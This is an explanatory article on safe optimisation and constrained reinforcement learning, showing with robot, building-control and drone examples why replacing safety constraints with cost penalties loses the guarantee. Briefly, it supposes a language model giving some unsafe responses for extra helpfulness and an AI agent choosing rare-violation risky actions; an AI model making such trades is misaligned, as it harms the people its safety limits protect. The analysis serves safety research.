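# Replacing safety constraints with a cost penalty, and why the guarantee is lost

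## What does it mean to replace safety constraints with a cost penalty?

Replacing a safety constraint with a cost penalty means turning a requirement that a system must meet into a penalty added to the quantity it minimises. Engineers routinely do this in optimisation, control and machine learning, because minimising a single number is easier than minimising one while also satisfying a set of rules.

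Consider a delivery robot in a warehouse. It has to reach a loading bay, keep clear of people, and arrive with enough battery to get back to its charger. Its designer could write the job down as a constrained problem:

minimise travel time, subject to (seconds within a metre of a person) ≤ 0 and (percentage of charge used) ≤ 80

Travel time is the *task cost* here, the quantity, separate from safety, that the designer asks the system to minimise. Much of the literature instead maximises a reward, which is the task cost with its sign flipped. Each of the two inequalities is a *constraint*, a requirement that a solution must meet whatever its task cost. A route's *violation* is the amount by which it breaks a constraint. It is 5 points for a route that uses 85 percent of the charge, and zero for a route that meets the constraint. A route is *feasible* if it meets every constraint and infeasible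 otherwise.

The designer could also fold everything into one sum:

minimise travel time + w₁ × (seconds within a metre of a person) + w₂ × (percentage of charge used)

The numbers w₁ and w₂ are *weights* that convert the safety quantities into units of task cost, so w₂ is in seconds of travel time per percentage point of charge. This version doesn't rule out any route. It selects the one with the lowest total, even if that route includes a few seconds very close to a person. To set w₁, the designer has to decide how many seconds of delivery time a second near a person is worth, which the constrained version doesn't require.

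### The two penalty formulas

Write f for the task cost and g for the quantity under a constraint. Two formulas go by the name of penalty, and they behave differently:

- weighted sum: f + w·g
- hinge penalty: f + w·max(g − limit, 0)

The weighted sum charges for all of g. The hinge penalty charges only for the part of g above the limit, so that meeting the constraint with room to spare earns nothing. Suppose the robot has three routes, all of them well clear of people, and a weight of one second per percentage point of charge:

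| Route | Travel time (s) | Charge used (%) | Weighted sum | Hinge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70 | 130 | 60 |
| B | 75 | 50 | 125 | 75 |
| C | 50 | 85 | 135 | 55 |

The constrained problem has route A as its answer, since C breaks the battery limit and B is slower. Neither penalty finds it at this weight. The weighted sum favours B, which spends 15 extra seconds to save charge that nobody needed. The hinge penalty favours C, which gains ten seconds and incurs a charge of only five for the violation. Other weights do better: the hinge penalty selects A at any weight above 2, the weighted sum only at weights between about 0.67 and 0.75. (Whether some finite weight always works for the hinge is the question of exact penalties, which comes later.)

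The limit of 80 also has no effect on the weighted sum. Subtracting it from g would lower all three totals by the same amount without changing their ranking. B would still rank first if the designer changed the limit to 40 or 90.

For the time spent near people, the two formulas give the same result, because that time can't be less than zero. They differ wherever a solution can beat its limit. In most safety problems, the designer doesn't want to reward a solution for doing so. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which reducing the cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. They therefore score algorithms for constraint violation with the hinge form, max(0, cost − limit). Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make the same distinction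 in *Position*. They criticise the use of a weighted sum with fixed weights in deep learning, but exempt the classical methods that penalise only violations.

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) studied a case close to the warehouse robot in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated character, like those in video games, to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 percent of the time, staying off forbidden terrain 99 percent of the time and having energy left 99 percent of the time. In the penalised version, each requirement had a fixed weight, which they subtracted from the reward at every step on which the character broke it. That reward doesn't include the 90 and 99 percent targets, so the only way to meet them is to try different weights and check the results. They tried seven values for each weight, from a tenth to ten times the scale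 of the main reward. With the marker requirement alone, many of the seven runs gave a good policy. With two requirements, 2 of 49 runs met both and still did the task well. With all three, none of the 343 runs did.

A finer search might have found a suitable weight, but the designer would still have to search. Ray and colleagues point out that a designer can't look up the right weight for a desired safety specification before training. That weight depends on the shadow price, which is how much the task cost falls when the constraint is loosened by one unit, and the designer seldom knows this in advance.

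### Policies, discounting and constrained decision processes

The three routes above were fixed plans. A real robot acts, sees what happened and acts again, and some of what happens is chance, such as a person stepping out from behind a shelf. The designer therefore chooses a *policy*, a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state. It is usually written π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error, using a numerical score. Because of chance, the same policy can run without incident one time and produce a near miss another time.

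Costs also occur over time and must be added up. Most work in this area uses a *discount factor* γ, a number below one that multiplies a cost once for each step into the future, so the total is c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … With γ = 0.99, a cost 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of the same cost today. Discounting is convenient for travel time, but for safety it means that a later collision counts less than an imminent one, which few designers would say they intended.

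A *constrained Markov decision process* puts these pieces together: a sequential decision problem with a reward to maximise, or a task cost to minimise, and limits on one or more expected accumulated costs. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name. In symbols:

minimise F(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i, where Cᵢ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here cᵢ is the i-th safety cost at a single step, dᵢ is its limit, E is the average over runs, and F is the same kind of sum for the task cost. Without constraints, some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state. Roy and colleagues note that this is not true in general once constraints are added, and the best policy may have to randomise. Suppose the limit is an average of one second near people per delivery, and a shortcut puts the robot near people for ten seconds while a detour avoids them. The best policy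 may then be to take the shortcut at random on one delivery in ten. This policy is feasible because it meets the limit on average, but it sends the robot straight through the people whenever it takes the shortcut.

### Four kinds of guarantee

So a constraint can itself be weaker than it sounds, and it matters which one the designer has in mind. From strongest to weakest:

1. *Per-step.* The limit holds at every step of every run: c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ limit for all t, with probability 1. The robot never comes within a metre of anybody.
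2. *Joint.* The probability that the robot breaks any constraint at any step of a run is at most δ. With δ = 0.01, at most one delivery in a hundred contains a breach of any kind.
3. *Expected.* The accumulated cost, averaged over runs, stays under a limit: E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d. Single runs may exceed it. This is the guarantee in a constrained Markov decision process.
4. *Average over training.* The total safety cost of the whole training process, divided by the number of training steps, stays under a limit. Careful behaviour late in training can offset reckless behaviour early on.

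The joint and expected guarantees can differ widely. Suppose that under one policy, one delivery in a hundred has 50 unsafe steps, and under another, every second delivery has a single unsafe step. Both average half an unsafe step per delivery, so an expected constraint allows either both policies or neither. Yet the probability of a breach is 1 percent for the first policy and 50 percent for the second. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes that, for a process that has to stay below a maximum temperature, the constrained formulation gives only statistical guarantees and does not prohibit individual violations.

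A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps can still guarantee safety at a chosen probability, because the probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected (undiscounted) number of them. A designer who wants δ = 0.01 can therefore hold the expected number to 0.01. Wachi, Shen and Sui call this a conservative approximation in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It would reject the first of the two policies above, even though that policy's 1 percent breach probability was acceptable. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) also show in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a suitable expected constraint can imply the joint one, though the two are not equivalent.

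The fourth guarantee covers the training period. An expected limit on the finished policy doesn't restrict how many people the robot bumps into while it is learning, which matters a great deal on a warehouse floor, though hardly at all in a simulator. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the average cost over all of training, but they acknowledge that a run that swings between very safe and very unsafe behaviour can score the same as a steady one. If every policy during training met the expected limit, the average would meet it too, but the average can meet the limit even when some of the policies don't. According to Mestres and colleagues, the common methods for expected constraints generally do not guarantee them throughout learning.

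Wachi and colleagues observe that stronger guarantees usually reduce task performance, so a designer may have good reason to settle for a weaker one. A penalty with a fixed weight provides none of the four guarantees by itself. The level of safety reached by the end of training is a by-product of the weight.

### Why designers use penalties anyway

Ramirez and colleagues argue against fixed penalties but acknowledge their advantages. A penalty gives the designer a single objective that any standard optimiser can minimise, without extra variables or a procedure for moving solutions back inside the limits. It works for any differentiable problem, and each training step takes about as much computation as it would without the safety term.

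A penalty also lets training start from any solution, so the designer doesn't have to find a safe one first. Some methods keep every intermediate solution feasible, but only if training starts from a feasible one, and a newly initialised neural network controlling a robot is unlikely to meet the constraints.

A further reason applies in reinforcement learning. If the task cost and the safety cost share a discount factor, the penalised total over a run is the sum of the penalised costs at each step, so the designer changes one line of the cost function and leaves the learning algorithm alone. Wachi and colleagues give this compatibility as a reason for the expected constraint's popularity. The joint constraint lacks it because the probability of at least one breach is not a sum of per-step costs, and most researchers who want that constraint resort to approximations or extra assumptions.

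A penalty is sometimes the right description of the problem. If the designer would like the robot to use less battery but has no particular limit in mind, battery use is a preference, and the designer wants the robot to trade it against time. Penalties cause trouble only when they replace requirements that were never meant to be traded off.

### Where the two methods came from

The penalty method goes back to an address that Richard Courant gave in 1941 and published in 1943. Gustafsson and Stenberg (2025), in *Finite element methods for elastic contact*, find this credit justified as far as optimisation is concerned. In *Variational Methods for the Solution of Problems of Equilibrium and Vibrations*, Courant wanted to find the shape of a membrane under pressure when a frame clamps its edge. Because clamped edges made the calculation awkward, Courant let the edge move freely and added to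 the energy a large weight times the squared displacement along it, as if springs held the edge in place. Courant described rigid constraints as "only idealized limiting cases of very large restoring forces". The edge approaches being fixed as the weight tends to infinity, but a larger weight also means that the calculation needs more terms for reasonable accuracy, so Courant advised a compromise. This was sensible because a tiny displacement of the membrane's edge does no harm.

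Lagrangian relaxation developed separately, in problems such as scheduling and routing. Fisher (2004), in *The Lagrangian Relaxation Method for Solving Integer Programming Problems*, a reprint of a 1981 review, notes a 1963 proposal by Hugh Everett but dates the method's real beginning to 1970, when Michael Held and Richard Karp used it on the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Arthur Geoffrion named it in 1974. The method takes each difficult constraint, adds a weighted multiple of g minus its limit to the task cost, and minimises the total. The minimum is a lower bound on the true answer because the best feasible solution has g at or below its limit. That solution's relaxed total is therefore no higher than its task cost, and the relaxed minimum is no higher than that total. In the warehouse table the relaxed minimum is 125 − 80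 = 45, below the 60 seconds of route A. Researchers used such bounds to rule out large parts of a search. The relaxed solution often broke a constraint or two, but this mattered little because the search for a feasible solution continued, and Fisher reports that small changes to a nearly feasible solution frequently produced a good one.

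## When does a small task gain outweigh a safety violation?

A designer who trains a warehouse robot on a penalised cost deploys the minimiser of that cost directly, with no later search to repair it. The designer therefore needs to know exactly when the minimiser breaks a constraint.

### The exchange rule

Take the best feasible solution x and some other solution y that breaks the constraint. Under the hinge penalty, the total for x is just its task cost f(x), because its violation is zero. The total for y is f(y) + w·v(y), where v(y) is its violation. So y has the lower total when

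f(x) − f(y) > w·v(y)

The optimiser breaks the constraint whenever doing so reduces the task cost by more than the weight times the violation. In the warehouse example, route C beat route A because it saved ten seconds and incurred a penalty of five.

A minimiser picks the route with the lowest total, however small the margin. If C had saved only 5.01 seconds, it would still have the lowest total by a hundredth of a second. A person might call that a tie and choose the safe route, but a minimiser would do so only if the designer added a rule for near-ties.

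Dividing both sides by v(y) turns the rule into a rate: y wins if it saves more than w units of task cost per unit of violation. The penalised optimum is therefore safe only if no unsafe solution has a rate above w. Suppose the robot also had a route D that took 48 seconds and used 82 percent of the charge. Route D would save 12 seconds for 2 points of violation, or 6 seconds per point. A weight of 3 was enough to rule out C, but the robot would now break the limit by taking D. A weight that looks adequate with a weak optimiser can therefore fail with a stronger one, which searches more solutions and may find one with a higher rate.

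### The shadow price as the threshold

When the problem is well behaved, the best available rate is the shadow price λ, also called the Lagrange multiplier. If p(u) is the lowest task cost any solution can reach when the designer raises the limit by u, then p(0) is the lowest task cost in the original constrained problem, and λ is the rate at which p falls as u increases from zero.

A problem is convex if a blend of any two allowed solutions is also allowed, and neither the task cost nor the constraint quantity of the blend exceeds the same blend of the two original values. In a convex problem, loosening has diminishing returns: the first bit of loosening saves at least as much per unit as any later bit. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Duality*, a set of lecture slides on convex optimisation, derive the inequality that makes this precise:

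p(u) ≥ p(0) − λu

To prove this, let g be the constraint quantity measured from its limit, so that g ≤ 0 means safe. For any positive weight w, the minimum of the task cost f plus w·g is a lower bound on p(0), as in Lagrangian relaxation. In convex problems, the bound usually becomes exact at w = λ (for example, if some solution meets every constraint with room to spare). Every solution then satisfies f + λg ≥ p(0). A solution that breaks the limit by u has g = u, so its task cost is at least p(0) − λu.

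A hinge penalty adds w·u to that solution's total, making it at least p(0) + (w − λ)u. If w is above λ, every violation raises the total and the optimum stays safe. If w is below λ, a small enough violation lowers the original objective by close to λu and adds only w·u in penalty, so the optimum is unsafe. When w equals the threshold, which is the shadow price λ, safe and unsafe solutions can tie. *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (Jerez, Goulart and colleagues, 2013) therefore relies on a theorem that requires a weight strictly above the multiplier for the penalised and constrained problems to have the same minimisers. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models, gives a short proof for several constraints at once, each of which needs a weight above its own multiplier.

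In Boyd and Vandenberghe's interpretation, the more a constraint limits task performance, the larger its multiplier λ. If a designer gives all constraints the same penalty weight, the ones that limit performance most therefore fail first.

Without convexity, the shadow price can be badly misleading. In the original warehouse example, raising the battery limit from 80 to 81 percent saves no time because route A remains the fastest feasible route, so the shadow price is zero. But the hinge penalty still needs a weight above 2, because exceeding the limit by 5 points makes the faster route C available. The shadow price doesn't reflect this saving because it measures only the effect of very small changes to the limit.

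### A two-percent change in the weight

A very small problem shows how abruptly the outcome can change. Let x be a robot's speed in metres per second, anywhere from 0 to 10, and let the limit be 1. The task cost is −x, so every extra metre per second is worth one unit:

minimise −x on [0, 10], subject to x ≤ 1

The constrained answer is x = 1. Raising the limit by u lets the robot go u faster and lowers the task cost by u, so the shadow price is 1. With a hinge penalty, the total above the limit is

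−x + w(x − 1) = −1 + (w − 1)(x − 1)

At w = 0.99, the total falls by 0.01 for every unit of extra speed, so the optimum is x = 10. The violation there is 9, the task gain is 9 and the penalty is 0.99 × 9 = 8.91, for a net gain of 0.09. At w = 1.01, the total rises by 0.01 per unit and the optimum stays at x = 1. At w = 1, every speed from 1 to 10 has the same total.

The jump comes from the straight-line task cost, which makes the tenth unit of speed worth as much as the second. If the task cost is instead (10 − x)²/18, the shadow price at the limit is still 1, but extra speed has diminishing value, and for weights between 0 and 1 the optimum is x = 10 − 9w:

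| Weight | Violation, straight cost | Net gain, straight cost | Violation, curved cost | Net gain, curved cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.125 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| 0.99 | 9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00045 |
| 1.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the curved cost, setting the weight slightly too low does only slight damage. A designer who doesn't know the shape of the trade-off can't tell which column applies. In both columns, the net gain shrinks towards zero as the weight approaches the threshold, but the optimiser still takes it, however small.

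### Two simulated vehicles

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, tested penalties on two tasks that directly conflict with the safety limit. In one, a simulated drone follows a vertical loop that peaks at 3.5 metres, but the ceiling is at 3 metres. In the other, a simplified wheeled vehicle follows a curve that swings 2.5 metres to either side, but the lane ends at 1.8 metres. They trained ten policies with a penalty weight of 1 and ten with a weight of 1,000, and ran each policy 1,000 times.

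| Task | Weight | Runs without a violation | Tracking error (m) | Worst violation (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 1 | 47.3% | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Drone | 1,000 | 99.9% | 1.14 | 0.004 |
| Lane | 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 | 8.12 |
| Lane | 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 | 0 |

The lane policies with the low weight roughly halved their sideways error but left the lane in almost every run. The trade was much worse for the drone. More than half of its flights went above the ceiling, while the tracking error fell by 14 centimetres, and the 95 percent confidence intervals of the two tracking errors overlap.

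The exchange rule can't explain all of this, because it describes the minimiser, which a learned policy only approximates. The curve never goes more than 0.7 metres beyond the lane, so a vehicle 8 metres outside the lane was no longer following the path and wasn't trading safety for better tracking.

### Heating and cooling in 54 buildings

A cleaner test compares two versions of an optimiser that reliably finds the minimum, with the versions differing only in how they treat the constraint. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on simulated heating, ventilation and air conditioning in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* They used the NeurIPS 2026 Smart Buildings Challenge, a competition that scores a controller by a weighted sum of comfort loss (0.6), energy cost (0.2) and carbon emissions (0.2). Comfort loss is an estimate of the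 productivity occupants lose when a room's temperature leaves its comfort band.

The controller uses *model predictive control*. Every five minutes, it uses a model of the building to predict the effects of possible actions, solves an optimisation problem over those predictions and applies the best action. In the hard version, the predicted temperature of every zone must stay inside its comfort band. The soft version instead adds a hinge penalty to the objective for each degree outside the band. Both versions use the same model, solver and comfort bands. The penalty weight is measured in watts per degree per zone, so at a weight of 3,000 the controller will incur up to 3,000 watts of modelled energy and carbon cost to bring one zone one degree closer to its band.

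Chen and colleagues ran both versions for 30 simulated days on the challenge's 30 training scenarios (six buildings in five climates each) and then on 48 new buildings. The table gives the average loss per step in thousandths. Both columns include the competition's weights, so they add up to the score, and lower is better.

| Controller | Comfort loss, 30 training | Energy and carbon, 30 training | Comfort loss, 48 unseen | Energy and carbon, 48 unseen |
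|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | 0.16 | 8.34 | 0.59 | 10.47 |
| Soft, weight 100,000 | 0.16 | 8.34 | 0.59 | 10.47 |
| Soft, weight 10,000 | 0.16 | 8.32 | 1.10 | 10.39 |
| Soft, weight 3,000 | 1.04 | 8.10 | 44.75 | 8.21 |
| Soft, weight 1,000 | 137.5 | 4.64 | 629.0 | 1.89 |

(The hard constraint doesn't bring comfort loss to zero. It applies to predicted temperatures, which can be wrong, and sometimes no action can bring a zone into its band in time.)

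On the training scenarios, the soft version matches the hard one at the two highest weights. At a weight of 3,000, it saves 3 percent on energy and carbon but has more than six times the comfort loss, which makes its score 7.5 percent worse. At 1,000, it largely fails to protect comfort, and comfort loss is about 130 times what it was at 3,000. That change looks more like the straight-line example than the curved one.

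These weights are the controller's own, in watts per degree. Chen and colleagues converted the shadow price into the units of the score to compare it with the competition's weight on comfort, which is 0.6. Lowering the controller's weight from 10,000 to 3,000 raises the comfort part of the score by 0.88 and lowers energy and carbon by 0.22. Dividing 0.88 by 0.6 gives about 1.47 units of unweighted comfort loss, so each unit saves about 0.15 units of energy and carbon. The competition's weight is roughly four times that. By the competition's standard, the savings did not justify the violations, which the controller allowed because its internal weight was too low.

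The 0.15 is an average over an interval. With diminishing returns, the first small violation saves more than the average, so the figure right at the comfort limit could be higher.

The best soft controller in training, with a weight of 10,000, scored 0.2 percent better than the hard constraint on the training scenarios but 3.9 percent worse on the 48 unseen buildings. There, comfort loss nearly doubled for a saving of less than 1 percent on energy and carbon. The score was more than 1 percent worse in only 6 of the 48 buildings, and by climate the gap ranged from zero in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore to 11.6 percent in Phoenix. Chen and colleagues attribute this variation to the shadow price, which varies with the building and the climate. A weight of 3,000 was only a poor choice in training, but it made the score 379 percent worse on the new buildings.

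Jerez and colleagues describe the same difficulty within a single system. A predictive controller solves a new problem from every state it reaches, and each problem has its own multipliers. The weight has to exceed the largest multiplier over all the states from which the problem can be solved. The designer generally doesn't know this maximum in advance, so has to treat the weight as a tuning parameter.

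The tuned weight didn't fail everywhere. On the competition's hidden test buildings, the hard constraint scored 0.01185 and the soft version with a weight of 10,000 scored 0.01184. The leaderboard gives only one number per entry, so it can't show whether a few buildings did badly. The study also used a single simulator and planned only one step ahead. A controller with a longer horizon would count the later benefit of heat it supplies now, and its thresholds could be different. (Chen and colleagues also trained reinforcement learning policies, for which a weight above the shadow price wasn't enough, a matter for the later discussion of adjusting weights during training.)

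### When the violation is worth it

Comfort in an office is a service requirement, and lives don't depend on it. A slightly cold office makes its occupants somewhat less productive, and an owner can reasonably weigh that against the heating bill. If the lost productivity is worth less than the extra heating would cost, meeting the comfort requirement exactly is a mistake.

Chen and colleagues make this case for the penalty themselves. They scored the 30 training runs again with lower weights on comfort. This is valid because the controllers never receive the score and the simulator records its three parts separately. With a comfort weight of 0.2, the hard constraint was still as good as the best soft one. At 0.06, the soft controller with a weight of 3,000 scored 1.8 percent better, and at 0.02 it scored 2.5 percent better. At 0.006, the soft controller with a weight of 1,000 was 28 percent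 better. The hard constraint loses its advantage at a comfort weight of about 0.15, which matches the estimated shadow price. Both figures come from the same runs, so the match follows from arithmetic and is not separate evidence.

The controller that scores 28 percent better uses 44 percent less energy and carbon than the one with the hard constraint, but causes about 860 times the comfort loss. It scores better only because the new score gives comfort a hundredth of its original weight. An owner who cared that little about comfort would be right to choose it.

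So the reply is correct to the extent that the designer can state and defend how much task gain would justify a violation. A designer who has no such figure for the risk of hitting somebody, or who thinks no amount of time saved would justify that risk, still sets one by choosing a weight.

Chen and colleagues also mention a practical advantage of the soft version. On a cold morning it may be impossible to warm a room into its temperature band within five minutes. The hard-constrained problem then has no solution, and the controller needs a fallback rule (theirs minimises the violation first and the cost second). The soft version still has a solution, which brings the room as close to the band as the penalty weight makes worthwhile.

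### Who can tell that the requirement has changed?

Ramirez and colleagues raise an objection to penalties that applies even if good weights are easy to find. A constraint sets a required level, such as "no unsafe responses" or "a fairness gap of zero". The finished system either meets that level or doesn't, so other people can check, report and dispute the claim that it does. Anyone who relaxes the requirement has to change the stated level, which others can see.

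A weighted sum sets no explicit limit on violations. Lowering the safety weight relaxes the requirement as effectively as raising a limit would, but it can pass for routine tuning because designers adjust weights all the time. In one example from Ramirez and colleagues, where at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, finding a suitable weight took seven training runs. In a similar search, an extra run with a lower safety weight wouldn't attract much attention. Ramirez and colleagues also describe a language model that is supposed to give no unsafe responses but ends up giving a few in exchange for being modestly more helpful, although nobody wrote that trade down. In another of their examples, a classifier has a small fairness gap, but its developers judge it on accuracy alone, so the gap never appears in the results.

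A hinge penalty, which Ramirez and colleagues exempt from their criticism, does contain the limit. That helps, but the limit can give false reassurance. In the speed example, lowering the weight from 1.01 to 0.99 raises the robot's speed from 1 metre per second to 10, while the limit in the code stays at 1. The comfort bands in the building study can mislead in the same way, since they were identical for all the soft controllers.

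The argument is about what a penalty makes easy, and its examples are hypothetical, not documented cases of developers quietly relaxing a requirement. A team could also train with a penalty, publish a required safety level separately, and test the finished system against it. The test, rather than the training objective, would then restore most of the accountability. Training with a constraint requires such a test too, because a model that meets the constraint on its training data can still break it on new data, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge.

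## Can a large enough penalty restore the constraint?

A designer who finds that a weight is too low can raise it. In the speed problem, where the task cost is −x and the limit is x ≤ 1, a hinge weight of 1.01 was enough to hold the robot to its limit. The hinge is an *exact penalty* in that problem, meaning that at some finite weight, minimising the task cost plus the penalty solves the constrained problem. Some other penalties are not exact at any weight, and even the hinge can fail in problems that involve chance.

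### Quadratic, hinge and barrier penalties

Courant's springs charged for the square of the membrane's displacement. A squared penalty on the robot's speed gives

minimise −x + (μ/2)·max(x − 1, 0)²

Above the limit, the derivative is −1 + μ(x − 1), which is zero at x = 1 + 1/μ. The robot exceeds its limit by 0.1 metres per second at μ = 10 and by 0.001 at μ = 1,000, and the violation never reaches zero, however large μ is. The violation remains because the quadratic penalty has zero slope at the limit. A slight increase in speed there adds almost nothing to the penalty but lowers the task cost at a rate of 1. A hinge penalty has its full slope as soon as the robot exceeds the limit.

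More generally, a quadratic penalty with a large weight μ leaves a violation of roughly λ/μ, where λ is the shadow price. A designer who knows λ can correct for this by starting the penalty below the limit. For example, penalising speeds above 0.99 with μ = 100 puts the optimum at exactly 1. But the same designer could also have used a hinge penalty with a weight just above λ.

The quadratic penalty's advantage is that it is smooth. The slope of the hinge total jumps from −1 to w − 1 at the limit, so an algorithm that follows the slope with a fixed step size can overshoot far below the limit. With a weight of 100 and a step size of 0.01, a single step from a speed of 1.005 cuts the speed to 0.015, and the algorithm then needs 99 steps to climb back.

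A *barrier penalty* works from the other side. It grows as the solution approaches the limit from inside and becomes infinite at the limit itself. With a logarithmic barrier, the speed problem becomes

minimise −x − m·ln(1 − x)

and for m between 0 and 1 the optimum is x = 1 − m. This is safe for every such m, at the price of a margin of m that the robot doesn't use. The designer can shrink m to come closer to the limit. The logarithm has no value beyond the limit, so the search has to start from a feasible solution.

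The barrier's guarantee also requires the exact value of the constraint quantity and an optimiser that never steps across the limit. Reinforcement learning estimates the safety cost from sampled runs, so neither condition holds. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared twelve algorithms on nine simulated robot tasks, each with a limit of 25 on the average safety cost of a run. IPO, the algorithm with a logarithmic barrier, ended above the limit on eight of the nine tasks, with an average cost as high as 34.7.

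Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the low returns of both IPO and a hinge method called P3O to the abrupt change of slope near the limit. Their penalty is a straight line above the limit that bends smoothly into a curve below it, so a policy earns some credit, up to a cap, for staying further below the limit. They state a theorem that this penalty recovers the constrained solution whenever its weight η is at least the largest Lagrange multiplier.

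The speed problem is a counterexample. Its multiplier is 1, but when η is above 1, the new penalty puts the optimum at x = 1 − α·ln η, where α sets the ceiling on the credit. With η = 2 and α = 0.5, the robot travels at 0.65 metres per second, although 1 would have been safe. The penalty therefore behaves more like a barrier than an exact penalty. This is consistent with experiments by Hazra and colleagues, in which the penalty had the lowest violations in two of three families of tasks.

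### The viability kernel

In a sequential problem, failure can become unavoidable before it happens. A robot that travels at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. If it is 1.5 metres from a shelf, no action will prevent the collision. The robot is already outside the *viability kernel*, which is the set of states from which some policy avoids failure for ever.

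A penalty on the collision itself therefore has to influence a decision that the robot makes earlier, while it can still stop. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows when it does. The paper adds a penalty p to the task cost at the moment of failure and proves that there is a finite threshold p\*. For every p above p\*, all the optimal policies of the penalised problem avoid failure from every state in the kernel and are also optimal for the constrained problem.

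The theorem assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, meaning that an action in a given state always leads to the same next state, and that the task cost per step is bounded. It also assumes that any system outside the kernel fails within a fixed number of steps, T, whatever actions it takes.

Raising p beyond the threshold does no harm in theory. An optimal policy that starts in the kernel never incurs the penalty, so its total doesn't depend on p.

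### The threshold penalty

Written for a task cost, the threshold in discrete time is

p\* = [C_safe + (c_stay − c_leave)/γ − c_out·(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ)] / γ^T

Each term comes from comparing a policy that leaves the kernel with one that stays:

- C_safe is the discounted task cost of the best safe policy, taken from the state in the kernel where that cost is highest.
- c_stay is the highest task cost of a single step that stays in the kernel, and c_leave is the lowest task cost of a step that leaves it or starts outside it. Their difference is the most that the policy can save in the step on which it leaves. The formula divides it by γ because that step comes before the others.
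- c_out is the lowest task cost per step outside the kernel. The factor after it adds this up, with discounting, over the time that remains before failure.
- γ^T is the discount on a penalty that arrives T steps later.

The bracket is an upper limit on what a doomed run can save compared with a safe one. Dividing by γ^T makes the penalty large enough to outweigh that saving even after the longest possible delay. With a discount factor of 0.9 and T = 100, this multiplies the bracket by about 38,000.

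If the task cost of a step lies between 0 and 1 and the designer assumes the worst for every term, the threshold simplifies to 1/((1 − γ)·γ^(T+1)):

| Longest time to failure (steps) | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 102 | 1,002 |
| 10 | 32 | 112 | 1,011 |
| 50 | 2,156 | 167 | 1,052 |
| 100 | 418,000 | 276 | 1,106 |

The values in the first column grow exponentially because a low discount factor gives almost no weight to a crash 100 steps away. A discount factor closer to one fixes this but introduces another problem. At γ = 0.999, a safe policy may accumulate a discounted task cost of up to 1,000, while a crash ends the run and avoids all further task cost. The penalty has to exceed the avoided task cost even when the crash is only one step away.

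The formula gives a sufficient penalty, and a smaller one may be enough. But the penalty actually needed can also grow exponentially, as in an example from Massiani and colleagues where the formula is exact. A robot drives along a shelf, incurring a task cost everywhere except at the far end and earning a reward while it falls off the near end. In their setting, a fall that lasts one unit of time requires a penalty of 4.4. By the same formula, a fall that lasts five units requires 295.

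*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses a simpler version of the argument, in which the system stays in the unsafe state forever and incurs a penalty C at every step. For task costs between 0 and 1, any C above 1/γ^H is then enough, where H is the longest time to failure. This threshold also grows exponentially with H.

The task cost also affects the threshold. Massiani and colleagues simulated a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with a discount factor of 0.6. When the only reward was 1 for reaching the target orbit, any positive penalty was enough. When they instead rewarded the satellite for being near the target distance at any speed, the required penalty rose to 111. The new reward also covered states in which the satellite was moving too fast to recover, which made some of those states attractive. A different task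 cost, which discouraged high speed and thrust, required a penalty of 136.

A designer who can recognise a lost state early can apply the penalty there instead of at the crash. Shortening the delay from 100 steps to 10 reduces the figure in the first column of the table from 418,000 to 32. Recognising a lost state early requires some knowledge of where the viability kernel ends, which designers seldom have.

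Any deterministic system with finitely many states has a finite T, though it may be very large. Continuous models often have no finite T. A pendulum can take arbitrarily long to fall if it starts close enough to upright, and in a standard model of walking, some falls take infinitely many steps. Massiani and colleagues regard such predictions as flaws in the models. They cite simulations and experience with real robots, which suggest that if a walker can avoid falling at all, it can stop within two steps.

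### Rare violations

The assumption of deterministic dynamics matters more. In a deterministic system, an action that takes the system out of the kernel always leads to failure, so the policy incurs the full penalty. In a stochastic system, an unsafe action may almost never incur the penalty.

Suppose an action earns an extra reward b and causes a violation with probability q, and the penalty for a violation is P. The action raises the expected total whenever

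b > q·P

With reward b = 1, violation probability q = 0.0005 and penalty P = 1,000, the expected penalty is 0.5, which is less than the reward, so the optimiser chooses the risky action. A robot that takes it 1,000 times has a 39 percent chance of at least one violation. A penalty above 2,000 would rule this action out, but ruling out an equally rewarding action with q = 0.0001 would take a penalty above 10,000. For any finite penalty, the optimiser will still choose a risky action with this reward if q is small enough.

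Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a paper on AI agents that act through software tools, gives a formal version. A safe action earns 0. A risky action earns G with probability 1 − ε and otherwise breaks the constraint, for a penalty of M. The risky action has the higher expected reward whenever (1 − ε)G > εM, which rearranges to

ε < G/(G + M)

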